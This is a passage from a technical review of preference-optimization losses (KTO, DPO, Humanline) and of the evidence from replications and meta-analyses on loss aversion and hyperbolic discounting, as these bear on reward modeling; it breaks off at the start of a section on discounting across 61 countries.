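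The weights mainly compensate for unequal amounts of data. If there are ten bad answers for every good one, the rule gives a λ_D of 10 to 15. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good answers, set λ_D to 13.33, and still got a better model than they did with DPO. Later work often treats the weights this way. *SLIME* (2026) describes them as a way to handle imbalanced data, and the KTO runs in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used 1.0 for both. The psychological vocabulary has outlasted the asymmetry. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) still calls λ_D and λ_U "loss-aversion weights", and a table in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists KTO's loss as "Asymmetric".

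Replications that put the typical λ well below 2.25 would leave standard KTO unchanged, because it doesn't use that number. The bias-aware methods for robots and simulated walkers use a bias model to find the values behind biased choices, whereas KTO is designed to maximize value as people perceive it. Setting λ to 2.25 in KTO would build loss aversion into the objective rather than correct for it.

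### Changing the curve

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts of KTO by altering them one at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-β-SFT, on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers. They measured accuracy on several tests, including difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Version | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, default | 52.6 | 53.5 |
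| Bad answers weighted double (λ_D = 0.5) | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| Good answers weighted double (λ_D = 2) | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| No reference point (z₀ = 0) | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| Concave value curve | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| Linear value curve | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.3 | 39.0 |

The version with λ_D = 0.5 has an implied λ of 2, the closest of these to the 1992 estimate, and it lost 22 points on BBH. Weighting good answers double also hurt performance, so the results favor equal weighting over either extreme. They don't support the milder tilt toward good answers that was recommended. The model scored 50.6 on BBH with λ_D = 0.75 (a λ of 1.33) and 45.4 with λ_D = 1.33 (a λ of 0.75), and it scored 52.0 on GSM8K with both. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a 4:3 tilt toward good answers worked best on three other datasets, but that equal weighting worked best in their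 experiments with imbalanced UltraFeedback data.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. If so, each score has a margin of error of about ±7 points, and removing the reference point might have made no real difference on that test. The default also wasn't the best setting on a programming test, where it scored 30.9, compared with 32.2 for λ_D = 0.5 and 32.8 for λ_D = 1.33.

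The shape of the curve seems to matter more. With a linear curve, every further cut in the probability of a bad answer lowers the loss by the same amount, so the curve doesn't limit how far training pushes that probability down. This is a plausible reason for the collapse on BBH.

The concave version of KTO uses log(logistic(·)), the same curve as DPO. It flattens for large gains but gets steeper for large losses, until it is nearly a straight line. Across six tests it averaged 36.4, almost the same as DPO's 36.1, while default KTO averaged 39.9. Most of KTO's lead over DPO in this experiment disappeared when the curve stopped flattening for losses. KTO keeps prospect theory's flattening on both sides, but not its loss aversion. However, there are reasons other than psychology to want a curve that flattens.

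### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also make a broader claim. They argue that DPO and PPO, the algorithm most often used for RLHF, succeed partly because they already contain human biases. To support this, they define a family of "human-aware losses", or HALOs. A loss belongs to the family if, apart from a constant, it is an average of terms of the form

a × v(r − reference point),

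where r is a log ratio like the one in KTO, possibly rescaled, a is any nonzero number, and v is a curve that never decreases. They then prove that DPO belongs to the family, and so does PPO-Clip, the usual form of PPO.

The proof does not establish that either method is loss averse, because the definition of a human-aware loss doesn't require v to be steeper for losses or to flatten in either direction. A straight line qualifies, as in the linear version of KTO that scored 6.1 on BBH, and so does a loss-tolerant curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they chose the name "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, and do not mean that a simple formula is fully aware of human behavior.

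DPO's curve weighs losses more than gains. A loss of 2 on its scale counts 2.5 times as much as a gain of 2, but a loss of 0.1 counts only 1.05 times as much as a gain of 0.1. This asymmetry comes from the logistic rule for choices between two answers, not from experiments with gambles. If these methods worked because of loss aversion, DPO should beat default KTO, which has no loss aversion. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, KTO usually did as well or better.

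PPO-Clip fits the psychological account even less well. It limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). The value curve has a ceiling for a token that did better than expected, so large losses can outweigh large gains, but it has a floor and no ceiling for a token that did worse, so large gains outweigh large losses.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two other methods, SLiC and conditional fine-tuning. The latter two don't count as human-aware because their losses are not pure comparisons with a reference model. The researchers trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the other methods at every size, but the difference was statistically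 significant only from 13 billion parameters up. This is some evidence that comparisons with a reference model help, but the experiment doesn't test loss aversion. The four methods also differ in many other ways, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that it is hard to say whether being human-aware is useful in itself.

A larger lead for KTO over DPO with human judges than with GPT-4 would be better evidence for a psychological effect. Hired annotators preferred the KTO model's answers to the fine-tuning answers in 72.9% of comparisons, against 62.1% for DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. KTO's lead was thus 10.8 points with people and 5.2 with GPT-4, but with only 214 human comparisons for each method, chance could easily produce a gap of this size between the two leads.

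The gains on GSM8K are also hard to explain by human perception, because an AI produced the training labels and the test answers were either right or wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a curve for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. They leave open which curve would describe raters, and studies of rating are needed to establish whether raters are loss averse at all.

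### Ignoring mislabeled answers

The *KTO* paper contains another explanation that doesn't depend on psychology. An answer's influence on training depends on the slope of the curve at that answer's reward. With β = 0.1, an answer 50 nats from the reference point has about one thirty-eighth of the influence of an answer at the reference point. If training has made an answer labeled good much less likely, that answer has little influence under KTO, but with the concave curve it has almost twice the influence of an answer at the reference point.

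KTO should ignore mistaken labels, but it may also never learn good answers that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out this risk and recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions.

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues arrived at curves of this kind from classification theory. They call a loss symmetric if its values at z and −z add up to a constant for every z. The logistic curve has this property, but DPO's loss, which uses the logarithm of that curve, does not. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random. With a symmetric loss, the average loss on the noisy labels is 0.6 times the average loss on the correct labels, plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both. Nishimori and colleagues extend this result to errors that favor one side of a pair, such as those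 of a rater who always prefers one model's output.

Their proof is for pairs of answers, but the same arithmetic works for KTO's single answers if good and bad ones are mislabeled equally often and λ_D equals λ_U. So both explanations imply that the curve should flatten for losses, but loss aversion implies a heavier weight on bad answers, while resistance to random errors implies equal weights. The results on BBH and GSM8K fit equal weights better.

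Equal weights (λ_D = λ_U) also matter when raters contradict each other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the best model under DPO can still give B a higher probability than A if B is likely enough under the reference model. With β = 0.1, B would have to be at least 58 times as likely as A under the reference model. They also prove that a KTO update with equal weights always makes A more likely relative to B.

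This guarantee can fail with the λ from the 1992 experiments. Suppose the split is again 60:40, λ_D = 1, λ_U = 2.25, and the model initially gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%. Each answer receives both good and bad labels, and the bad ones now count for more, so the loss pushes down on both answers. Under Ethayarajh and colleagues' equations, the first update makes B, the minority's choice, more likely relative to A. One of KTO's theoretical advantages over DPO therefore depends on leaving out loss aversion.

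A little direct evidence also suggests that KTO works better than DPO on poor data. In *SeaPO* (2025), training on pairs where both answers might be correct made performance fluctuate slightly with DPO and improved it modestly with KTO.

### Humanline and probability weighting

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restored the probability weighting that KTO had left out. They wanted to explain why models usually learn more from answers they have just produced (online training) than from a fixed collection (offline training). They propose that people form an impression of what a model tends to write, and that the training data should match this impression. Freshly sampled answers match it better than another model's answers do, but they follow the model's true probabilities, while people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. A sample distorted to reflect this bias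 should therefore be better still.

Nobody has measured how people perceive the probabilities of a chatbot's possible answers. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh therefore assume that people distort these probabilities in the same way as they do for money, with an exponent γ between 0 and 1. To imitate this distortion, they ignore a token if its probability ratio, π/π_ref, is below a random threshold whose distribution depends on γ.

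The version they recommend is simpler and has two parts. Humanline clipping replaces the random threshold with fixed limits, so ratios below 0.22 count as 0.22 and ratios above 4.48 count as 4.48. Humanline syncing regularly replaces the reference model with the trained model from one step earlier.

PPO and the newer GRPO clip these ratios, typically to a range of 0.8 to 1.2, to keep training stable. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh prove that this clipping is a special case of their sampling procedure, and conclude that both methods already imitate human perception to some extent.

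The proof doesn't quite support that conclusion, because clipping is a special case of a general sampling procedure but not of the version that matches human probability weighting. The random threshold follows a beta distribution, whose two parameters are γ and 1 for human probability weighting. With Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61 for gains, the threshold averages 0.38 of its maximum, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so it varies a lot from token to token. The proof turns the threshold into a fixed limit by letting both parameters grow to infinity, but γ can't exceed 1 in the human case.

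Humanline nevertheless works well in practice. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh trained Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta, and had an AI judge compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. These are the percentages of comparisons it won, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Training loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
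| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

Humanline closed the gap between offline and online training for all three losses, and with GRPO it took less than a sixth of the time of online training. The result for KTO depends on the adjustment for length. Without it, Humanline raised KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online training. The results also depended on the quality of the offline data. For a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, Humanline matched online DPO with one set of offline answers (67.5% compared with 66.5%) but not with another (56.3%).

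Most of the improvement came from syncing. Without it, the models did about as badly as with ordinary offline training. Clipping was still needed to close the rest of the gap. Syncing changes what the model is compared with, so it has more to do with the reference point than with probability weighting. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh chose the clipping limits because they worked well, rather than deriving them from an estimate of γ.

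Humanline also helped in mathematics. A small model trained with GRPO solved 59.3% of test problems when it learned from its own fresh answers. With Humanline, it reached the same score while producing new answers only once every 64 steps. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh suggest that human perception might matter here because people invented the language in which the model reasons. They accept that prospect theory might not extend to language models, and say that their main aim was better training. A simpler explanation for the result is that clipping and syncing make training on older data more stable, which would help whether or not people misperceive probabilities.

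### Independent comparisons of KTO and DPO

In the experiment with Zephyr, replacing DPO with KTO raised the GSM8K score by 13.5 points. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found much smaller differences when training Qwen 2.5 models with the same code and data and changing only the loss. Across five runs of each method with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, KTO averaged 50.5% on GSM8K and DPO 49.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). With the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 83.9% and KTO 80.2%. None of the 19 alternatives to DPO that Li tested, including KTO, was significantly better than DPO.

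These experiments may understate what KTO can do. Li used the same learning rate for KTO and DPO, although Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times as high. But they used DPO's rate for KTO in most of their comparisons too. Li's training pairs came from the models' own attempts at the problems rather than from human raters, so they may have contained fewer of the errors and contradictions that KTO is supposed to tolerate.

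*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares KTO and DPO on computer programs, counting a program as good if it passes its tests. Models were trained with each method on the same set of programs, and their results differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on each of seven measures. In *Humanline*, which shares two authors with *KTO*, DPO was slightly ahead of KTO in all three columns of the table above.

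*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did find large differences between KTO and DPO, but neither was better in every test. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles, where an AI judge compared its summaries with human-written ones. When the model had first been fine-tuned only on Reddit posts, its summaries won 51% of the comparisons with KTO and 38% with DPO. When it had also been fine-tuned on news articles, they won 55% with KTO and 69% with DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how developers adapt a model to new material often matters more than the choice of loss.

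KTO has practical advantages that don't depend on higher scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it when developers have thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no matched pairs, when one kind of rating far outnumbers the other, or when labels are noisy. These reasons concern the data, so they would hold even if nobody were loss averse.

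## Replications and meta-analyses of loss aversion

Researchers in finance often use Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of λ, 2.25, in their simulations, and Tung and colleagues used it for some of their simulated users, but KTO does not use it. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, describe the sample behind the estimate: 25 graduate students at elite universities on the US West Coast, who chose between lotteries in three sessions with no money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman reported only the median, with no measure of how much the students differed, so it is unclear how typical 2.25 was even of this group.

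### Repeating the 1979 choices

In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and others published a large replication of the 1979 study that introduced prospect theory. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, they gave people in 19 countries and 13 languages 17 hypothetical choices about money, changing little from the original except the sums, and analyzed answers from 4,098 people. Ninety percent of the comparisons that directly test the theory replicated. Some effects were weaker than in 1979. The researchers think this may have more to do with how easy it was to reach participants in 2019 than with a flaw in the original. A third of the participants had already heard of loss aversion, but this had only a weak effect on their answers.

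This is strong evidence that the 1979 patterns recur, but it provides almost no information about λ. As Brown and colleagues explain, only a bet that mixes gains and losses can reveal λ. In one question, people who have received $1,000 choose between an even chance of doubling it and a guaranteed extra $500. Neither option involves a loss, so λ does not affect the choice. Other questions involve only losses, such as a choice between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In these, λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that most people find even bets to win or lose the same sum "distinctly unattractive", but the 17 questions included no such bet.

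Nilsson and Juslin argue in *Replications will not help* that choices between lotteries mostly measure how well people handle numbers and probabilities, so repeating the same questions cannot reveal anyone's attitude to risk. They point out that the patterns replicated most strongly in the most educated countries. That fits their argument but doesn't establish it, since those countries differ in many other ways.

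Their point about individuals matters more for reward inference. One person typically shows not much more than half of the expected patterns, so a theory can describe a group very well but hardly any of its members. For example, if 60% of people show each of ten unrelated patterns, a majority shows each pattern, but fewer than 1% of people show all ten.

### Estimates of the average

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) sought to replace 2.25 with an estimate from the whole literature. Their *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* combines 607 estimates from 150 articles that appeared between 1992 and 2017. The mean λ is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This range excludes both 1 and 2.25.

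The range is narrow because it describes an average over many papers, which differ much more individually. In the 2021 version, which had the same mean, the standard deviation between papers was about 0.74. Under the distribution that Brown and colleagues assumed, the middle 95% of papers fall between roughly 0.9 and 3.8, with a median of 1.8. The many study features that Brown and colleagues recorded, such as the country, type of reward and kind of participants, explained only 14% of the variation.

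A few extreme people can pull up a study's mean λ, because λ can't go below 0 but has no upper limit. Someone who weighs losses twice as much as gains (λ = 2) and someone who does the opposite (λ = 0.5) are equally far from neutral (λ = 1), but their average is 1.25. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median for the same group, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

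An earlier meta-analysis, by Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart in 2018, found a much lower average λ of 1.31. According to Brown and colleagues, the meta-analysis used 19 estimates from 17 articles, all published experiments with mixed gambles whose raw data were available. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted the same version of prospect theory to every dataset rather than taking λ from the articles. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, report that the lower end of the confidence interval was 1.1 and that only six of the 19 estimates showed significant loss aversion.

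Brown and colleagues covered a far wider range of evidence, including field experiments, stock prices and television game shows, but their results depended on each paper's methods and reporting choices. Walasek and colleagues removed those differences, but could do so for only 17 articles, and they left out studies that adapted their questions to earlier answers. In a third meta-analysis, from 2014, Nico Neumann and Ulf Böckenholt examined how shoppers choose between brands. Using 109 estimates from 33 studies, they put loss aversion at 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies.

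Selective publication probably raises the published average a little. A researcher who expects loss aversion and finds λ = 0.9 may not publish the result. Among the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected, many imprecise ones are very high and hardly any are very low. Selective publication could produce this pattern, but so could the fact that λ can't fall below 0. The 20 unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published papers did, or roughly 1.7, but with so few unpublished papers, the difference could be due to chance. The most precise estimates cluster between 1 and 2.

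Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, analyzed an even larger set of prospect theory estimates, 812 from 166 papers. They studied the curvature of the value function and the weighting of probabilities. They left out loss aversion because Brown and colleagues had just covered it, so their results can't be compared with the two figures for λ. Their averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which means the curve flattens faster than with the 1992 exponent of 0.88.

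The exponents matter because researchers can't observe λ directly. They calculate it from choices, and the result depends on the curve they assume. Suppose a person is indifferent between taking and refusing an even bet to win $200 or lose $100, and weights both probabilities equally.

| Assumed value curve | Calculated λ |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.00 |
| Exponent of 0.88 for gains and losses | 1.84 |
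| Exponents of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, sums in dollars | 1.32 |
| The same exponents, sums in cents | 1.10 |

The last two rows describe the same person, bet and curve. Brown and colleagues warn that when the exponents for gains and losses differ, λ changes with the unit of money, so its value is meaningless unless the unit is stated. Of the 302 estimates in their data that assume a power curve, 112 allow different exponents. On average, the choice of curve made little difference to the published values, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.31 and 1.955. But anyone who takes λ from one paper and the exponents from another can end up modeling a person who matches neither paper's results.

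Imai and colleagues found that the best predictor of the parameters they studied was the method researchers used to elicit people's choices, although prospect theory implies that the method should make no difference. For loss aversion, the debate about methods has centered on small stakes.

### Small stakes and lists of bets

If people's sensitivity to gains and losses declines at the same rate, losing any sum hurts λ times as much as winning it pleases. A person who turns down an even bet on $100 should then also turn down one on $5. Studies by Yechiam, by Gal and Rucker, and by others found instead that people weigh small losses and gains about equally. In some of Gal and Rucker's settings, people gave gains more weight.

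Kellen Mrkva and others replied in 2020 that loss aversion was "alive and well" even for small sums. In one of their tasks, which Zeif and Yechiam describe, people accepted or refused a series of coin tosses in which they could win 6 euros or lose between 2 and 7. The average λ was above 1 in every study of risky choices, and above 2.25 in most. λ also correlated strongly with the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it.

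Zeif and Yechiam object to the list of bets. Most of the losses are smaller than the gain, so people who answer carelessly look loss averse. In a similar task with a gain of $100 and losses from $10 to $100, someone who answered at random would appear to have a λ of about 3.5. The losses also rise steadily, which may encourage people to look for a single best bet, as they would on a multiple-choice test. Refusing a bet also leaves things as they are, so a general preference for doing nothing can look like a dislike of losses.

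Zeif and Yechiam tested these objections online. With the original coin tosses, only 23% of 400 participants accepted an even bet to win or lose the same sum, much as Mrkva and colleagues had found. Shuffling the order of the bets lowered the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32. They then balanced the list, so that each bet offered a $6 gain against a loss of $4, $5, $6, $7 or $8. With this list, 51% accepted the even bet, and the average λ was 0.92. Across five studies with balanced lists and 2,001 participants, loss aversion was barely visible for losses averaging $40 (λ = 1.16) and clearer for sums such as $100 (λ = 1.54).

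The 0.92 estimate is limited by the way Zeif and Yechiam calculated it, which was to divide the gain by the smallest loss that a person refused. The smallest loss on the balanced list is $4, so nobody can score above 6/4 = 1.5, even with a true λ of 2.25. Their list therefore understates strong loss aversion, whereas the older lists overstate it. The even split over the $6 bet is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this calculation. The split probably didn't come from random answering, since participants accepted fewer bets as the losses grew. However, the sums were hypothetical.

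Whether people accept a bet also depends on the bets they have seen earlier. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges of gains and losses and reported that loss aversion could disappear or reverse. André and de Langhe objected in 2020 that the groups had faced different bets, and that λ was the same across groups when estimated only from the bets all of them had seen. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, a reply from Walasek and Stewart's side, concedes the point about λ but adds that the groups accepted those shared bets at very different rates. A gain of £10 seems large to someone who has seen gains of up to £20 and small to someone who has seen gains of up to £40. Prospect theory does not include this effect unless its reference point or curve changes with experience.

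More seriously, the same reply concludes that estimating each person's λ from risky choices is futile. When people in an existing dataset were ranked by λ, estimated separately from two random halves of their choices, the two rankings were unrelated. In tasks where people accept or refuse bets, the estimates also mix up λ with a general reluctance to accept any bet.

### Loss tolerance in the general population

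About half of the studies in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis used university populations. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, measured λ with real payments in three representative surveys of Americans, with 3,000 participants in total. In one survey, participants could take a bet with a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 50% chance of losing $12, an average loss of $1. Sixty percent took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. A group of 87 experts had predicted that 31% of the students and 30% of the general population would take it. Ten percent of the experts said they would take the bet themselves.

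One bet can't separate loss aversion from the curvature of the value function, so Chapman and colleagues also used a questionnaire of 10 or 20 choices in which a program picked each new question based on the person's earlier answers. The program's starting estimate was that people are strongly loss averse, with an average λ of 2.3. It still classified 57%, 47% and 55% of the representative samples as loss tolerant, compared with 16% to 32% of students. In the 20-question survey, a third of Americans had a λ below 0.57 and another third had a λ above 1.23.

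These people tolerated losses but were cautious about gains, so their choices did not simply reflect a fondness for gambling. Only 39% of them preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, compared with 49% of students, and 90% of them were risk-averse according to the questionnaire's curvature estimates. Outside the survey, loss-tolerant people reported more recent gambling, kept a larger share of their assets in stocks and had suffered more financial shocks.

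Cognitive ability predicted loss aversion better than any other characteristic that Chapman and colleagues examined. People who did well on nine reasoning questions were more loss averse, even after adjustment for income and education. Among respondents under 35 with a college education, 31% were loss tolerant, about the same as among students. This would explain why laboratories kept finding loss aversion, and it fits Nilsson and Juslin's observation about educated countries. A large American study by other researchers also found that loss aversion rises with cognitive ability, but a large Danish one found no relationship.

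Brown and colleagues' data seem to contradict this, since studies of the general population reported a higher λ than studies of students. Chapman and colleagues attribute the higher estimates to the choice of bets. One earlier survey of the general population reported a median λ of 2.38, but none of its 56 lotteries lost money on average, so it offered no bet that only a loss-tolerant person would accept. Its median also ranged from 0.12 to 4.47, depending on the assumed formulas. In a newer representative study, Delavande and others (2023) classified 43% of people as loss tolerant.

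The figure of one half calls for caution because the sums were small, and Zeif and Yechiam also found little loss aversion at such stakes in their own samples. In addition, losses were taken out of points participants had just received, which might have felt like someone else's money. However, Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people treat the points that way, and it fitted the choices very poorly.

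Careless answers could also push the result toward one half, but they can't account for all of it. When one sample answered again about six months later, 71% of the loss-tolerant people and 67% of the loss-averse people were still so, whereas random answers would have given about 50%. The two measurements of λ correlated at 0.38, about as well as repeated measurements of risk aversion and patience did. Measurements of an individual's λ are therefore more reliable than the split-half analysis suggests, at least with questions that adapt to the person. But with a correlation of 0.38, one measurement accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the next.

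### Dislike of losses or difficulty with bets

Even people who reliably refuse bets may do so for reasons other than loss aversion. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with payments that look like lotteries but carry no risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes containing sums of money. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes.

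If 50 boxes contain $18 and the other 50 contain −$10, a person with λ = 2 would refuse the lottery, because 0.5 × 18 − 2 × 0.5 × 10 = −1. But the mirror pays $4 for certain, so anyone who understands it and prefers more money should choose it over getting nothing. Participants still tended to demand a large gain before accepting a mirror, as they did with lotteries. In the lotteries, λ was between 1.5 and nearly 2. The apparent loss aversion, measured by how far choices departed from the average payoff, was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

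Prospect theory's pattern of over- and underweighting probabilities was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Participants' departures from the average payoff in the two versions correlated at 0.62. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk or loss is a mistake people make because such prospects are hard to value. Simplifying the arithmetic hardly changed the results, so he thinks people take shortcuts to avoid setting up the problem. With university students and five times the stakes, apparent loss aversion in the mirrors fell to 54% of its strength in the lotteries.

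Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analyzed the data in 2025 and came to a different conclusion. Simonsohn reports on Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the mirrors at exactly the amount they paid out and the lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of participants put a higher value on a plainly worse prospect, such as a 10% chance of $25 over a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

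People who are confused by the questions can appear to follow prospect theory. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, but the available answers run up to $25, so someone who answers at random will usually overvalue it. The same person will usually undervalue a 90% chance. Zeif and Yechiam found a similar distortion in lists of bets, where random answers produce a high λ.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no mistakes on the questions, the mean valuation of the mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory in every task. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also persisted. He adds that the questions were meant to train participants, who were corrected after each wrong answer, and that errors fell sharply as they progressed.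 His shorter *Reply to Data Colada* accepts that careless answers can produce these patterns, but says such answers are exactly the kind of shortcut the mirrors were meant to detect.

The median and the mean are compatible because at least half of the participants who answered every question correctly seem to have valued a typical mirror at or close to its true worth, while a minority erred, mostly in one direction. This is decent evidence that some apparent loss aversion is error, but weak evidence that most of it is, particularly in earlier experiments with simpler instructions and far fewer nonsensical answers.

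Follow-up experiments have produced conflicting results. Ferdinand Vieider reported in 2023 that people treat mirrors and lotteries almost identically when they simply choose between two options. Wu found large differences in another experiment with simple choices. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, have since run the largest test, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They studied aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, in which people change their preference when the chances of winning both prizes shrink in the same proportion. Both patterns were strong in risky choices but much weaker in riskless ones once participants understood that there was no risk.

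Bernheim and colleagues' results suggest that mistakes in riskless choices don't prove the matching risky choices are mistakes too. Some of the risky choices may still be mistakes, because the check on understanding missed a substantial share of objectively poor choices. Bernheim and colleagues also did not focus on loss aversion, the pattern for which the mirrors had matched the lotteries least closely.

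Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but denies that it undermines prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns it describes were rational, and they derived them partly from how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, which involve no risk. On this view, difficulty is one cause of loss aversion, not an alternative to it. Wakker points out that he and others used prospect theory in 2001 to remove such distortions from people's choices and get closer to what they really wanted, which is also the aim of a bias-aware reward model. Oprea's reply comes close to this position, since he regards the patterns as real and asks whether they express tastes or shortcuts.

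Liu and colleagues drew on myopic loss aversion, a relative of loss aversion, for their short-sighted investors. It is the tendency to avoid risk when one evaluates investments often. The usual explanation, that frequent feedback exposes people to more losses, is also under revision. Based on two new studies with more statistical power than earlier ones, *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) attributes the caution to how often people can change their investments, not how often they see results.

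### Four answers for loss aversion

Studies often find loss aversion, but not in every setting. In Brown and colleagues' data, 95% of the loss aversion coefficients with a known or reconstructed standard error are at or above 1, where values above 1 mean that losses weigh more than equal gains. The effect is much less reliable for stakes of a few dollars and in samples representative of the whole population. There is good reason, then, to design reward models that allow for loss aversion without assuming it is always present.

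The average loss aversion coefficient is probably between 1.3 and 2 in the kinds of experiments researchers usually run, and 2.25 is too high as a default. This range is too wide for some predictions. If the value curve is straight, Brown and colleagues' estimate implies that the average person would refuse a 50-50 bet to win $150 or lose $100, while Walasek and colleagues' estimate implies that they would accept it.

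In Chapman and colleagues' samples, 68% to 84% of students were loss averse, compared with only 43% to 53% of the American public. If a method gives everyone the same loss-aversion parameter λ above 1, it will assign about half of the public a bias opposite to the one they showed. A method that estimates λ for each person avoids this only if it allows values below 1 and has data on enough varied choices, including bets that lose money on average.

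It remains unclear why people refuse these bets. They may refuse because losses hurt more than equal gains please, because they misjudge what the bet is worth, because they prefer to leave things as they are, or because the other bets on the list affect their choice. A formula with λ can fit the refusals in all four cases, but λ measures how much a loss matters to the person only if the first explanation is right. Otherwise, there is little reason to expect the same λ in a choice that involves no bets.

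## Replications and meta-analyses of hyperbolic discounting

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) call the assumption of exponential discounting in most IRL research a significant limitation, because extensive research suggests that the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) fits human behavior better. The research they cite goes back to 1981 and bears on three claims, which need different evidence.

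The first claim is that people discount the future, so they prefer $100 now to a slightly larger sum later. The second is that their discount rate falls with delay, so they are less patient about a wait that starts now than about an equally long wait that starts next year. The third is that they reverse their plans as a reward comes near.

The myopic investors in Liu and colleagues' paper depend only on the first claim, because their discount rate never changes. The naive walker in Evans and colleagues' paper, who sets out for the café but gives in to the donuts, depends on the third claim.

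Researchers can test the first two claims in one session, but to observe a reversal they have to question the same people at least twice. Skalse and Abate point out that only discounting at a constant rate rules out reversals in every situation. A falling discount rate can therefore produce reversals, but only if people still have the same discount curve when the later date arrives.

### Two curves that produce reversals

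Economists mostly use a simpler formula than 1/(1 + kt), called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward has its full weight, and a reward at delay t has weight bδ^t, where δ is a steady discount factor and b further discounts every delayed reward. There is no present bias when b is 1, and the bias gets stronger as b falls. Economists usually write b as β, but this β is unrelated to the rationality parameter.

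The two formulas differ in when the reversal comes. As Cheung (2024) explains, a hyperbolic discounter switches to the smaller reward at some point before it is available, while a quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches only when it is available immediately. Suppose the choice is between $100 on one day and $110 the day after. With k = 1 per day, the hyperbolic discounter prefers the $100 once it is less than nine days away. With b = 0.9 and δ = 1, the quasi-hyperbolic discounter prefers the $110 until the day the $100 is available, then switches because the $110 is now valued at only $99.

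### Choices in 61 countries

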